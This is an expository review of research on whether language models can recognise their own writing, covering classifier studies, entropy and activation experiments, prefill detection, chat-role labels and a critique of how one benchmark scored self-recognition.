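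A model in this position should choose its own name from a list of ten, because no rival comes close to 33%, but answer "no" if asked whether it wrote the same text, because there is a 67% chance that one of the others did. This may partly explain why some models deny writing most of their own texts in individual tests, though a habit of answering "no" would produce the same result.

The calculation assumes that every token adds independent evidence, but tokens in real text depend on each other. A model that has started a bulleted list will probably continue it, so the tenth bullet point adds little evidence beyond the first. Treating each bullet point as new evidence would make the judge overconfident in both cases.

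The example also assumes that every text carries the average amount of evidence, but real texts vary in how typical they are of their author. If the evidence comes from many small, independent contributions, about one text in five would still point to the wrong model when the average is 1.5 nats. With an average of 15 nats, only about three in a thousand would point to a human author.

The number of candidates can't explain everything, because a pairwise test always has two. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 each had to pick out their own fable from a pair, and both did worse when the other fable was by a model than when it was by a person. Those results must be due to distance, missing labels or both.

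### What a trained classifier can do

Distance can't be the whole explanation, because texts by different models differ enough for a classifier to tell reliably which model wrote them. In the five-system experiment mentioned earlier, from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers to the same prompts from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per system and tested it on the remaining 1,000 from each. It identified the right system for 97.1% of the test answers. Classifiers trained to separate just two systems were 97.2% to 99.9% accurate.

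Much of the signature is in ordinary words. GPT-4o used "certainly", "overall" and "such as" more often, while Claude used "according to" and "based on" more often. A much simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of single words and two-word phrases was right 85.5% of the time. The first token of an answer was enough for about 50% accuracy.

These are habits of chatbot replies, and a classifier that relied on them might fail on other kinds of text. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four smaller open models and restricted how they could answer. The classifier's accuracy was 96.3% without restrictions, 93.0% when the models had to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they had to avoid lists, bold text and other formatting. Classifiers trained on one collection of prompts also worked on three others, with accuracies between 88.3% and 99.1%.

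The signature survives paraphrase as well, with a qualification. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rewrite the answers of the five chat systems in three ways:

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy (guessing scores 20%) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

The same model had rewritten all five systems' answers, so the remaining differences must be partly in what the answers included. The researchers trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text. Their results therefore show that a paraphrased answer still carries information about which system wrote it, but not that a classifier trained only on the original answers could identify the system from a paraphrase.

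The classifiers were less accurate when the sources were more alike. They identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written an answer only 59.8% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. When the answers all came from one Llama model with different sampling settings, the classifiers could tell no pair of settings apart with more than 59.6% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy should fall when the texts differ little, so these results make the 97.1% more convincing.

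Sun and colleagues also tested base models, and the result doesn't fit well with the idea that similar post-training makes assistants alike. Their classifier identified the base versions of the four open models 87.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the post-trained versions. For Llama and Qwen alone, accuracy was 81.7% before post-training and 97.8% after it. The base models were continuing web pages while the post-trained models were answering questions, so post-training may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that post-training can make models write less like humans without making them all write alike.

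The systems in this study date from 2024, and later models might have converged further. Russell and colleagues ran a comparable test on stories by newer models. They trained some classifiers on the answers to their questions about each story and others on the text itself. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the sources. F1 combines how many of a source's stories the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that source.

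| Information given to the classifier | Human or AI | Which of the six sources |
|---|---|---|
| 39 features of style | 85.8% | 60.4% |
| 257 features of the narrative | 93.2% | 68.4% |
| All 304 features | 96.0% | 77.3% |
| The text itself (best classifier) | 99.9% | 99.8% |

With the narrative features, the classifier, like a language model, separated human stories from AI stories well but often confused one model's stories with another's. Its six most common confusions were all between models. With the full text, it told models apart almost as well as it told human stories from AI stories.

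The features describe a story in broad terms, while the text also contains the exact words and punctuation. Some of those details may be trivial. When Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed one of these stories to Gemini 3 Flash in the tests by Desai and colleagues, its explanation cited a mixture of curly and straight apostrophes. A near-perfect score on raw text could therefore reflect such details rather than deep differences in how the models write. The score still shows that the text contains enough information to identify its author, so distance alone cannot explain why language models fail to do so.

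### Knowing which habits belong to which model

The classifiers had thousands of examples labeled by author. A language model has to work out from its training data which habits belong to whom, and those data help much more with telling human text from AI text than with telling one model's text from another's. Anything written before chatbots existed is human, and public datasets pair human documents with AI ones. Desai and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI wrote 31.1% of the tokens in a filtered sample of web pages from August 2026. Most of that text is presumably unlabeled, but they think seeing so much of it probably helps models detect AI writing.

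Text labeled with the specific model that wrote it is much scarcer, and hardly any is labeled with the model being trained, because other people can only publish text under that model's name after its release, when its pretraining is over. Datasets that identify the model behind each text cover older models, which fits the finding that models rarely name recent versions. Post-training gives a model practice with its own answers, but it can be rewarded for a good answer without learning how that answer differs from Gemini's.

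This argument is an inference from how training works. Outsiders can't count the labels, because the leading developers don't publish their training data, but some indirect evidence supports it. When Panickssery and colleagues trained models on labelled summaries, GPT-3.5 became far better at recognising its own summaries. Llama 2 improved much less, so labels may be necessary but not sufficient.

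Sun and colleagues also tested what happens when a classifier has no labelled examples from one model. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five chat systems, trained the classifier on five of the six, and gave it answers from the sixth. When Grok was left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. With labelled examples from both, it could tell the two apart 97.7% of the time. The classifier had no option for an unknown author, so it had to attribute Grok's answers to another system. Grok's answers still had features that distinguish them from ChatGPT's, but the classifier couldn't learn that those features were Grok's without labels.

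Human authors provide another comparison, because people usually publish under their own names. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, one at a time and without a list of candidates. The 15,136 reviews came from 3,342 reviewers, and neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.4% of the reviews. It rarely named the exact model version behind an AI text, although there were far fewer models than people to choose from. Evidently, a large number of candidates doesn't prevent a model from naming an author whose other work it has seen.

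Fable 5.2's success depended heavily on how much the author had published. For short stories and novel excerpts, it named 4% of the authors who had no profile on the book-rating site Goodreads, and all of those with more than 10,000 ratings. On the discussion site Reddit, it identified 2% of comments by people who had not posted in that forum during the previous year, and 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts there. Desai and colleagues also asked models to rate how familiar they were with a person's name. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identified at most 4.2% of texts by people they rated as completely unfamiliar, and about 60% of texts by those they rated as very familiar.

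Desai and colleagues think exposure in training data may plausibly explain why models can identify AI authors too. Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of texts from eight other developers, often mistaking their models for better-known ones. The researchers add that distillation would produce the same pattern.

The comparison with people has a weakness, because a person's subject and citations can reveal who they are. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about the topic of each of 34 recent papers on language processing and asked it to name two researchers who work on that problem. One of the two was an author of the paper in 12% of cases, and in 53% when Opus 5.5 had the title and abstract. When it had the full text and had to name the author, it was right for 76% of the papers. Fable 5.2 named the author of 80%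 of public peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, but only 17% of the rest. Chat assistants write about whatever their users ask for and have no earlier papers to cite, so a judge has fewer clues to a model's identity than to a researcher's, even with the same number of labelled examples.

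## Do models react to their own text without being asked who wrote it?

Some chat models do. In May 2026 G. and Lindsey reported that five chat models, without being asked who wrote the text, each predicted the next token more confidently when reading their own answers than when reading the other four models' answers. A model can therefore react to its own text even when it can't say that the text is its own. The reaction may not amount to recognising an author, because a model might be just as confident about any text that goes the way it expected.

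Other researchers have looked for similar reactions. Testing for a model-specific signature requires comparing a model's text with other models' text, but not all of these studies did so. Some used only human text, and others gave the model a fixed text and changed only whose turn in the conversation it appeared in.

### Measuring a model's confidence

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If p_v is the probability that the model gives to token v, the entropy is:

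H = −Σ p_v log p_v

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and natural logarithms give a result in nats. If only three tokens are possible, probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give an entropy of 0.39 nats, while 40%, 30% and 30% give 1.09 nats. The entropy is zero when one token has a probability of 100%.

Unlike perplexity, which depends on the tokens that actually appear, entropy describes the model's uncertainty before it sees the next token.

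G. and Lindsey began with two very different kinds of text. Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. An entropy of 1.74 nats is about the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens. The gap is weak evidence about self-recognition, because web pages differ from chat answers in subject and layout as well as author.

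### Five models read each other's answers

A comparison is fairer when all the models answer the same questions. G. and Lindsey gave 20 prompts, such as "What causes earthquakes?", to Llama and four other chat models: Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. They then fed all the answers to Llama and recorded its entropy at each token. They presented each answer three ways: as the assistant's turn in a chat, as the user's turn, and as plain text without chat formatting.

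Llama had its lowest entropy on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. To check whether Llama's answers were simply easier to follow, the researchers had each of the five models read every model's answers in the assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's had been the easiest, all five models should have had their lowest entropy on Llama's. If each model's lowest value had fallen on one of the five sources at random, all five would match their own answers once in 3,125 times.

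This comparison tests directly for a model-specific signature, because every text came from a chat model and only the model that wrote it changed. But the five models came from five developers, so the result doesn't show whether a model reacts differently to its own text than to text by an earlier version of itself. G. and Lindsey also note that the models were well behind the leading ones and that the prompts were simple.

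They found a related difference in Llama's activations. Llama read conversations in which the assistant's turns were either its own or came from Qwen-2.5-3B, a much smaller model. The directions that represented entropy and surprise in one case were nearly at right angles to those in the other, even though the reading model and the chat format were the same.

### Size, training and personas

The effect grew with model size. G. and Lindsey tested two or three chat models in each of four size classes. At about 2 billion parameters, entropy on a model's own text was about the same as on other models' text, or slightly higher. At about 70 billion, it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower. The paper's abstract claims more broadly that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text "across model families and size classes", which seems inconsistent with the result for the smallest models.

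Post-training also matters. The base version of Llama showed no special reaction to the chat version's answers, but this is a weak test by itself because the base model hadn't written those answers. G. and Lindsey ran a better test on OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developer published versions from several stages of training. They had each version read its own text and the other models' answers.

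The first stage after pretraining was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then used pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answers that a program could check.

| Training completed | Entropy on own text, assistant's turn | Entropy on own text, user's turn or plain text |
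|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | About the same as on others' text | About the same as on others' text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| DPO | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower, with a somewhat wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

The effect appeared before reinforcement learning, when the model had not yet trained on its own attempts. That is surprising if a model must practise on its own output to recognise it, as Ackerman and Panickssery suggested for Llama 3. G. and Lindsey think that training only on the assistant's turns may be enough to produce the effect. Such training would make the model more confident in those turns, and its confidence could then grow as it reads one expected token after another. They don't claim to have a full explanation, and they compared training stages only in OLMo-3.

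A model's own text might also stand out only because it is in the standard assistant voice. To test this, the researchers told all five models to write and read as a pirate, and then as a scientist. Every model still had its lowest entropy on its own text both times. In a separate test, Llama wrote in eight personas and read each text under all eight. Its entropy was lowest when the reading persona matched the writing persona, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant. So voice affects entropy but doesn't fully explain why a model's own text stands out.

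### Is a model's own text just more predictable?

The main objection is that a model's entropy could be low on its own text even if it doesn't recognize the text. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so those tokens also tend to have high probability when it reads the text back. If reading high-probability tokens also makes its next predictions more confident, its entropy will be low.

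G. and Lindsey found that this does happen. They gave Llama a fixed context, added one token to it, and measured how much the entropy changed. By varying the added token from the most probable to much less probable ones, they could isolate its effect. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the token, ΔH is the change in entropy after it, and S is the token's surprise, or −log of the probability the model gave it. The number a measures how strongly the model reacts to surprise, and β is the change in entropy when the token's surprise equals its expected value, H.

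Suppose, using invented numbers, that H is 1 nat, a is 0.2 and β is zero. A token with a probability of 80% has a surprise of 0.22 nats, so it would lower the entropy by about 16%. A token with a probability of 5% has a surprise of 3 nats and would raise the entropy by about 40%. A long run of expected tokens would lower the entropy a little at a time.

The value of a was similar for the chat model in a chat, the chat model on web pages and the base model on web pages. β was near zero on web pages but strongly negative in chats, so entropy fell in chats even after a token that was no less surprising than expected. Surprise therefore doesn't fully explain the low entropy in chats. The extra drop may come from the chat format, since this experiment compared chats with web pages rather than one model's text with another's.

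The researchers also changed the activations directly. Pushing them towards the pattern for a surprising token raised the entropy, and pushing them the other way lowered it. This shows that the model's internal measure of surprise affects its confidence and doesn't just accompany it.

Another of their experiments supports the objection more strongly. They asked Llama to "think of a food" but started its reply with "Haggis is", a phrase Llama had produced when asked to describe haggis. Text that someone else places at the start of a model's reply is called a prefill. Llama's continuation had higher entropy after this prefill than when the same words began its answer to the request to describe haggis, and the same happened with all eight subjects tested. The words were Llama's own in both cases, but after "think of a food" they didn't fit the reply it was about to give. When free to choose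 a topic, the chat model tended to pick the same one repeatedly, while the base model's choices varied more.

Low entropy therefore seems to indicate that a text continues as the model would have continued it, more than that the model wrote it. Usually both are true, because a model's own answer normally follows the course that the model would take. They can differ when someone moves the model's words to another context, and also with famous texts. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a follow-up without Lindsey, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had very low entropy on texts it had memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, yet almost never claimed to have written them. Predictability alone is evidently not enough to make the model claim authorship, although the model had probably also learned who wrote the Declaration, which may explain why it didn't claim that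 text.

The controls still rule out several simple explanations. The cross-reading shows that the effect doesn't come from one model writing unusually easy text, and the effect also appeared outside the assistant's turn and in other personas. But none of the controls matches the texts for predictability. A direct test would compare a model's entropy on its own answer with its entropy on another model's answer that it found equally predictable. If the entropy were still lower on the model's own answer, predictability could not be the reason.

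### What happens when someone asks

If a model simply reported its confidence when asked about authorship, its implicit reaction and its explicit report would depend on the same internal signal. G. and Lindsey tested this with prefills. They told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply, then asked it to answer a question and judge whether researchers had written that beginning.

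As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored results for the user's request with those from a different request. For example, after Llama had freely answered "think of a food", they might swap in the stored results for "describe haggis". In all eight subjects, such a swap could make Llama report a prefill when there was none.

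The reverse also worked in the five subjects where Llama reliably detected a short prefill. Llama had put a probability of 56% to 99% on the verdict "prefilled", but this fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth when the researchers swapped in the request that matched the prefill. The swap changed the verdict even when they made it after the reply was complete, just before Llama began to analyse it. Llama seems to compare the reply with what it was going to say only when it has to give a verdict.

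The researchers then split the effect of the swap into two parts. The part in the directions for entropy and surprise left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder reproduced the whole effect. They take this as evidence that the explicit report uses a different mechanism from the implicit reaction. The evidence comes from one model and concerns a mismatch between a reply and an intention, not a difference between two authors, because Llama had also written the prefills.

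*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar dependence on earlier intentions in Claude. Lindsey asked Claude to say the first word that came to mind after reading a sentence, but put a random word such as "bread" in its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. If he first added a pattern of activations representing bread to the tokens before the reply, Claude more often said that it had meant to say the word. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most clearly, though Lindsey stresses that such introspection is unreliable and usually fails. The experiment compares an intended word with a random one, so it can't reveal a writing signature.

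Within a single conversation, a model's behaviour can also conflict with what it says about who wrote the text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between options such as indie games and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's turn. They measured whether the model went back to its usual choice and whether it said, when asked, that the inserted text was not its own.

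Claude Opus 4.5 either disowned the inserted text or went back to its usual choice, but not both, in 32% of trials when the text was a complete earlier reply and 40% when it was the opening words of its current answer. With a complete reply, Claude went back to its usual choice without disowning the text in 28% of trials, and disowned the text but went along with it in 4%. With opening words, the corresponding figures were 12% and 28%. An unusual style mainly affected whether Claude disowned the text, and an unusual opinion mainly affected whether it went back to its usual choice. Claude could go back to that choice without recognising that it hadn't written the text. For example, it may have stuck with indie games simply because it still favoured them.

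G.'s results complicate the idea that the implicit and explicit mechanisms are separate. He showed Llama one-sentence news summaries outside any conversation and asked whether it had written each one. In a test with 20 of its own summaries and 20 human ones, Llama gave "me" a probability of about 85% for its own and 16% for the human ones. G. then pushed Llama's activations along a direction related to entropy. Pushing towards low entropy made Llama answer "me" for nearly every summary, including the human ones, and pushing towards high entropy made it answer "me" for almost none.

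So a direction related to entropy can control claims of authorship, although the corresponding directions had no effect on Llama's verdicts about prefills. The tasks may explain the difference, since Llama has no earlier intention to compare with a summary from elsewhere. The push raised or lowered the claims for both kinds of summary together, much as Ackerman and Panickssery's vector did, so it changed how readily Llama claimed a text without making it better at telling its own text from others'. The push worked mainly through the tokens before the summary. When G. applied it only to the summary itself, Llama claimed less of its own text whichever way he pushed.

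### A self that stops at the assistant's voice

G. also had Llama write summaries in 22 personas and then judge their authorship, both as the default assistant and in each persona. Llama wrote all of these summaries, so under the usual definition of self-recognition the right answer was always "me". The default assistant gave an 89% probability that it had written the librarian's summaries, but only 5% for the pirate's. It also claimed summaries by Llama's base model about as often as its own. Llama seems to treat text in the assistant's voice as its own, which leaves out some text it wrote and includes some it didn't.

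For each persona, G. subtracted the persona's average entropy on its own text from the assistant's average entropy on that text. The larger the difference, the less often the assistant claimed the text (a correlation of −0.81).

Comparing the reader with the writer failed to predict the claims of the more colourful personas, such as the pirate and the dragon. A better predictor was how much lower the persona's entropy was than the assistant's on the same text. G. also tried 22 other personas in place of the assistant as the point of comparison. The assistant was among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive readers, and he calls it privileged in this sense.

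He suggests that when Llama plays a pirate, it may be comparing the pirate and the assistant as possible authors of the text. That would explain why the pirate gave a 97% probability of having written the dragon's summaries, which are very unlike the assistant's. But the dragon gave only a 30% probability of having written the pirate's summaries, so the explanation is incomplete. For personas close to the assistant, the assistant was one of the worst points of comparison, ranking 15th to 22nd of 23. The evidence for this part is correlational and comes from one model, with 30 summaries per persona. It concerns differences between voices, not between models.

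### Can the hidden difference become an answer?

Researchers can also look for differences in a model's activations without asking it anything. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (*LLM Self-Recognition*, 2026) had four small models summarise 8,192 BBC news articles in one or two sentences each. Each model then read its own summaries and human-written ones, and the researchers averaged its activations over each summary. They trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the averaged activations, to tell the two groups apart.

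The table compares the classifier with perplexity. Each score is the chance that the method ranks a random summary by the model as more likely to be the model's than a random human summary. Guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Classifier, with article | Perplexity, with article | Classifier, summary only | Perplexity, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100% | 99.7% | 99.99% | 32.3% |
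| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.99% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.96% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

When the model could also see the article and the instructions, perplexity worked almost as well as the classifier. With the summary alone, it was near chance for the Llama models and worse than chance for Ministral, because the human summary was more predictable about two times out of three. Ardoin and colleagues think that Ministral may have seen the BBC summaries in training. Either way, the activations must contain some cue other than predictability that separates the summaries. Length and punctuation don't seem to be the main cue, since removing punctuation and capitals and keeping only pairs of similar length changed accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B by less than half a percentage point.

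The classifiers compared models' summaries with human text, so they may just be detecting that a summary is AI-written. The one trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations was 98.0% accurate with Llama's own summaries and 98.7% accurate with Ministral's. A detector of Llama's own style should not have done better on another company's model. Ministral's classifier did lose accuracy on the Llama models' summaries, from 99.9% to between 77% and 81%, so it had learned something less common across models. But Ministral also wrote the longest summaries, and the check for length did not include them, so length may have contributed to the drop.

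In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared each model's text with human text and, separately, with other models' text. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size on answers to questions about subjects such as medicine and finance. The models did poorly in individual tests, but their activations differed between sources, so Zhou and colleagues tried to use that difference to make the models answer correctly.

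They first collected activations for labelled examples of the model's own text and of text from the other source. For each group, they found 64 directions that captured most of the pattern. For each new text, they measured how strongly its activations aligned with each set of directions and attributed the text to the group with the stronger match. They then edited the model's last layer so that the model gave the corresponding answer. The table shows the models' accuracy before and after this procedure.

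| Model | Against people | Against ChatGPT | Against Qwen | Against Llama | Against DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.2% → 99.5% | 32.9% → 94.3% | – | 31.9% → 65.7% | 46.7% → 73.5% |
| Llama | 45.0% → 67.3% | 50.0% → 76.1% | 49.7% → 63.5% | – | 50.0% → 60.0% |
| DeepSeek | 63.6% → 98.3% | 38.2% → 95.0% | 45.4% → 86.3% | 48.0% → 72.5% | – |

The improvement is real, but it comes from the researchers' procedure, which classifies the text by source and then forces the model to give that answer. The scores in the table therefore measure how well the procedure, which had labelled examples of both sources, tells them apart. They don't mean that the models learned to report what they already knew. The results against other models show that the activations contain information specific to a model's text, though mostly less than the information that separates Qwen's or DeepSeek's text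 from human text.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the information is lost when the model converts its activations into a choice of words. A simpler explanation is that the model never learned to connect those features with the answer "yes". Classifiers trained on the text alone can identify its author, and activations preserve much of the text, so we should expect a classifier trained on activations to identify the author too. Separable activations therefore show that the information is available, while the entropy experiments show that a model's own predictions change.

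### A label for the model's own turn

In a conversation, a model can tell what it wrote much more easily, because the chat format labels each turn. Li, Li and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one behind *AwarenessBench*) studied how models use that label in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They supplied a short description and placed it in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, which normally holds the developer's instructions. Because the text was the same each time, any difference in the model's reaction had to come from the role. The experiment can't reveal a signature in the model's writing, because the text didn't come from the model.

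At each layer, they measured the distances between the activations for the three versions and calculated:

R = distance between user and system / average distance from assistant to the other two

A low value means the user and system versions are close together while the assistant version stands apart. The researchers calculated the same ratio for the other two roles. They counted a model as having a "self-index" if the assistant's ratio was the lowest for at least 80% of the texts at some layer after the first third of the network. Thirteen of 25 open-weight models met this standard.

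The label also affected the models' predictions when they weren't asked about authorship. In models with a self-index, moving a text from the user's turn to the assistant's turn tended to change the predicted next tokens more than moving it between the user's turn and the system message.

Only seven models reliably answered "you" when asked who had written the assistant message, and all seven had a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be about 0.004. Six other models had a self-index but did not use it to answer the question, which is another case of an internal difference that does not show up in what models report.

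Li and colleagues then edited the activations in six of the seven models, testing one of them both with and without written reasoning. In each layer, they took the eight directions in which the assistant and user versions of a message differed most, and replaced the assistant version's values with the user version's. The models then claimed the message as their own in at most 7% of answers. The opposite edit made them claim a user's message more often, though the size of this effect varied widely. In a guessing game, similar edits could also change whether a model acted as the player who had set the secret number, even though nobody asked it who had written anything.

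The researchers define a "functional self" as the ability to distinguish information that belongs to the model's role from information that comes from elsewhere, leaving subjective experience aside. A model could meet that definition by tracking labels, without any concept of itself. In at least one case, the label depended on a small formatting detail. Qwen3.8-27B's chat format adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. When the researchers removed this block and the model answered without reasoning, the probability of "you" fell from 79% to 10%. When the model could reason first, it still answered "you" 63% of the time.

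## Why do models name GPT or Claude when asked who wrote a text?

In a test from October 2025, ten models named a GPT or Claude model as the author of nearly every text, although those models had written only 40% of them. Some of the ten explained their choices, and they often linked good writing to the best-known models and misread unfamiliar version names. *Know Thyself?*, the paper by Bai, Shrivastava, Holtzman and Tan that reports the test, concludes that current models consistently fail to recognise their own text. The data clearly show a bias towards famous names, but they are weaker evidence that models cannot recognise their own text at all, because a model with a slight ability and a strong habit of answering "no" would have scored similarly.

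### Choosing from ten names

Bai and colleagues used the same ten models as writers and judges. Three were from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5). The others were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2, xAI's Grok 4 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to 20 prompts such as "Explain the importance of biodiversity conservation." Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length. It received each text with a question about who wrote it, but not the original prompt.

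In the naming task, the judge picked the author from a list of the ten models. The judges were right 10.3% of the time for one text length and 10.9% for the other, compared with 10% for random guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their answers for short texts and 97.7% for long ones. Only five judges ever named themselves for short texts, and only four for long ones. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right about all 100 of its own texts and wrong about the other 900.

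Favouring famous names does not alone explain a score of 10%. A judge that named only GPT and Claude models could still have scored 40% by correctly identifying the author of every text those four models wrote. If it could tell Claude's texts from GPT's but had to guess between the three GPT models, it would correctly identify the author of all 100 Claude texts and about 100 of the 300 GPT texts, for a score of 20%. The actual scores were about half that, so on average the judges could not reliably tell even these two developers apart.

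The paper says that neither score differs significantly from chance, but its calculation assumes 1,000 answers per length when there were 10,000. A score of 10.9% would be significantly above 10% if those 10,000 answers were independent, but they weren't, because all ten judges read the same texts. An advantage of less than one percentage point would hardly matter in practice anyway.

### How to read the yes-or-no scores

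In the second task, the researchers showed each judge a text and asked, "Did you generate this text?" The judges averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts, with individual scores from 47.9% to 90.0%. On the long texts they averaged 72.3%, with scores from 11.4% to 90.0%.

These figures look respectable until one compares them with what a judge could score without reading the texts. Each judge had written only 100 of the 1,000 texts, so "no" was the right answer 90% of the time. The researchers therefore also report F1, which ignores correct "no" answers:

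F1 = 2 × correct "yes" / (2 × correct "yes" + false "yes" + own texts missed)

The table shows four judges that ignore the text and an invented fifth judge with some real ability. The last column averages each judge's accuracy on its own texts with its accuracy on the rest, as St. Amand and colleagues do.

| Judge | "Yes" to its own 100 texts | "Yes" to the other 900 | Accuracy | F1 | Average of the two accuracies |
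|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.18 | 50% |
| "Yes" at random, half the time | 50 | 450 | 50% | 0.17 | 50% |
| "Yes" at random, one time in ten | 10 | 90 | 82% | 0.10 | 50% |
| Some real ability | 60 | 135 | 82.5% | 0.41 | 72.5% |

The fourth judge almost exactly matches the reported average for short texts. More generally, a judge that says "yes" at random to a share q of the texts can expect this accuracy:

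accuracy = 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q

Ten judges with no ability to tell the texts apart would therefore get the same 82.1% average if they said "yes" to about 10% of the texts, and the same 72.3% average if they said "yes" to about 22%.

GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok almost never said "yes", which puts them close to the first row of the table. They could reach about 90% accuracy while recognising almost none of their own texts. GLM claimed to have written nearly half of all the texts, so it resembles the judge that flips a coin. The lowest score on the short texts, 47.9%, was probably GLM's.

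Bai and colleagues find it counterintuitive that accuracy fell on longer texts, which should contain more clues to their author. Much of the fall may be due to Gemini, which mostly answered "no" to short texts but "yes" to long ones. The score of 11.4% is probably Gemini's, since a judge must answer "yes" to at least 79% of the texts to score that low. A fall from 90% to 11.4% in one of the ten models would lower the average by nearly eight points, out of a total drop of just under ten.

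Accuracy below 90% is a poor sign of failure, although the paper treats it as one. The hypothetical judge in the last row of the table falls short of 90% even though it recognizes 60% of its own texts and wrongly claims only 15% of the others. F1 is more informative, and all ten models scored below 0.30 on it, so none did as well as this judge.

A weaker ability would still fit the results. A judge that accepted 30 of its own texts and 135 of the others would have an F1 of 0.23, within the reported range, and an average accuracy of 57.5% across the two kinds of text. The paper gives 0.10 as the F1 for guessing, but a judge can reach 0.18 by saying "yes" to everything. A score is therefore evidence of recognition if it is clearly above 0.18, not merely above 0.10.

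### Do the models know who they are?

A model can't pick its own name from a list if it hasn't learned that name. To check whether models had learned their names, Bai and colleagues asked each one "Who are you?" ten times. Nine models gave the right family every time, but GLM identified itself as Claude half the time. The researchers suggest that this explains why GLM claimed so many texts as its own. If it identifies itself as Claude and associates Claude with good writing, it may claim any text that seems well written.

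They also asked each model what the other models were, using names such as "gemini-2.5-flash". All ten recognised the Claude and DeepSeek families, and GLM was the least recognised. This was an easy test because most of the model names contain the family name.

The other nine models therefore can't have done badly just because they didn't know which family they belonged to. But a model can know that it is Gemini without knowing how Gemini's writing differs from Claude's, and neither question tested whether the models knew such differences.

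Exact version names caused more trouble. Developers usually settle on a name late, so a model's training data may contain little or nothing about it. In one explanation, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5", the only correct answer for its own texts, on the grounds that OpenAI hadn't released it yet. Judges also drew conclusions from parts of a name. They suggested in one explanation that a "flash" model might favour speed over depth, and in others they dismissed GPT-4.1 mini as less sophisticated.

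For seven of the ten models, however, the family name was enough to find the right entry, because the list included only one model from that family. Asking for families also brought no improvement in a small preliminary experiment, and the yes-or-no task didn't require any names. Confusion about versions probably caused some of GPT-5's wrong answers, but it can't explain the results as a whole.

### Good writing and famous names

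The researchers favor the explanation that models rank one another. They collected the reasoning that GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM wrote during the naming task with long texts, then had a language model check it for the ideas that GPT, Claude or Gemini is more advanced than other models and that high-quality text comes from such models. Both ideas appeared frequently. Some explanations also relied on a model's country of origin. GLM, itself a Chinese model, wrote that one candidate "might have certain stylistic patterns or limitations" in English because it was Chinese.

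A ranking like this would produce the observed bias. All ten models wrote fluent short essays on familiar subjects, so a judge that credited good writing to the top models would credit nearly everything to them. But the ranking doesn't explain why judges named Gemini so rarely when they often ranked it with GPT and Claude. The six models outside the GPT and Claude families together received 6.0% of the answers for short texts and 2.3% for long ones. The word "flash" may have made judges less likely to choose the Gemini model on the list. Judges may also have favored GPT and Claude because they had seen those names most often.

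The reasoning also may not show what caused the answers, since a model may write a plausible justification for a choice it would have made anyway. The instructions for checking the reasoning listed GPT, Claude and Gemini as examples of top-tier models, which may have made the checker more likely to find the pattern.

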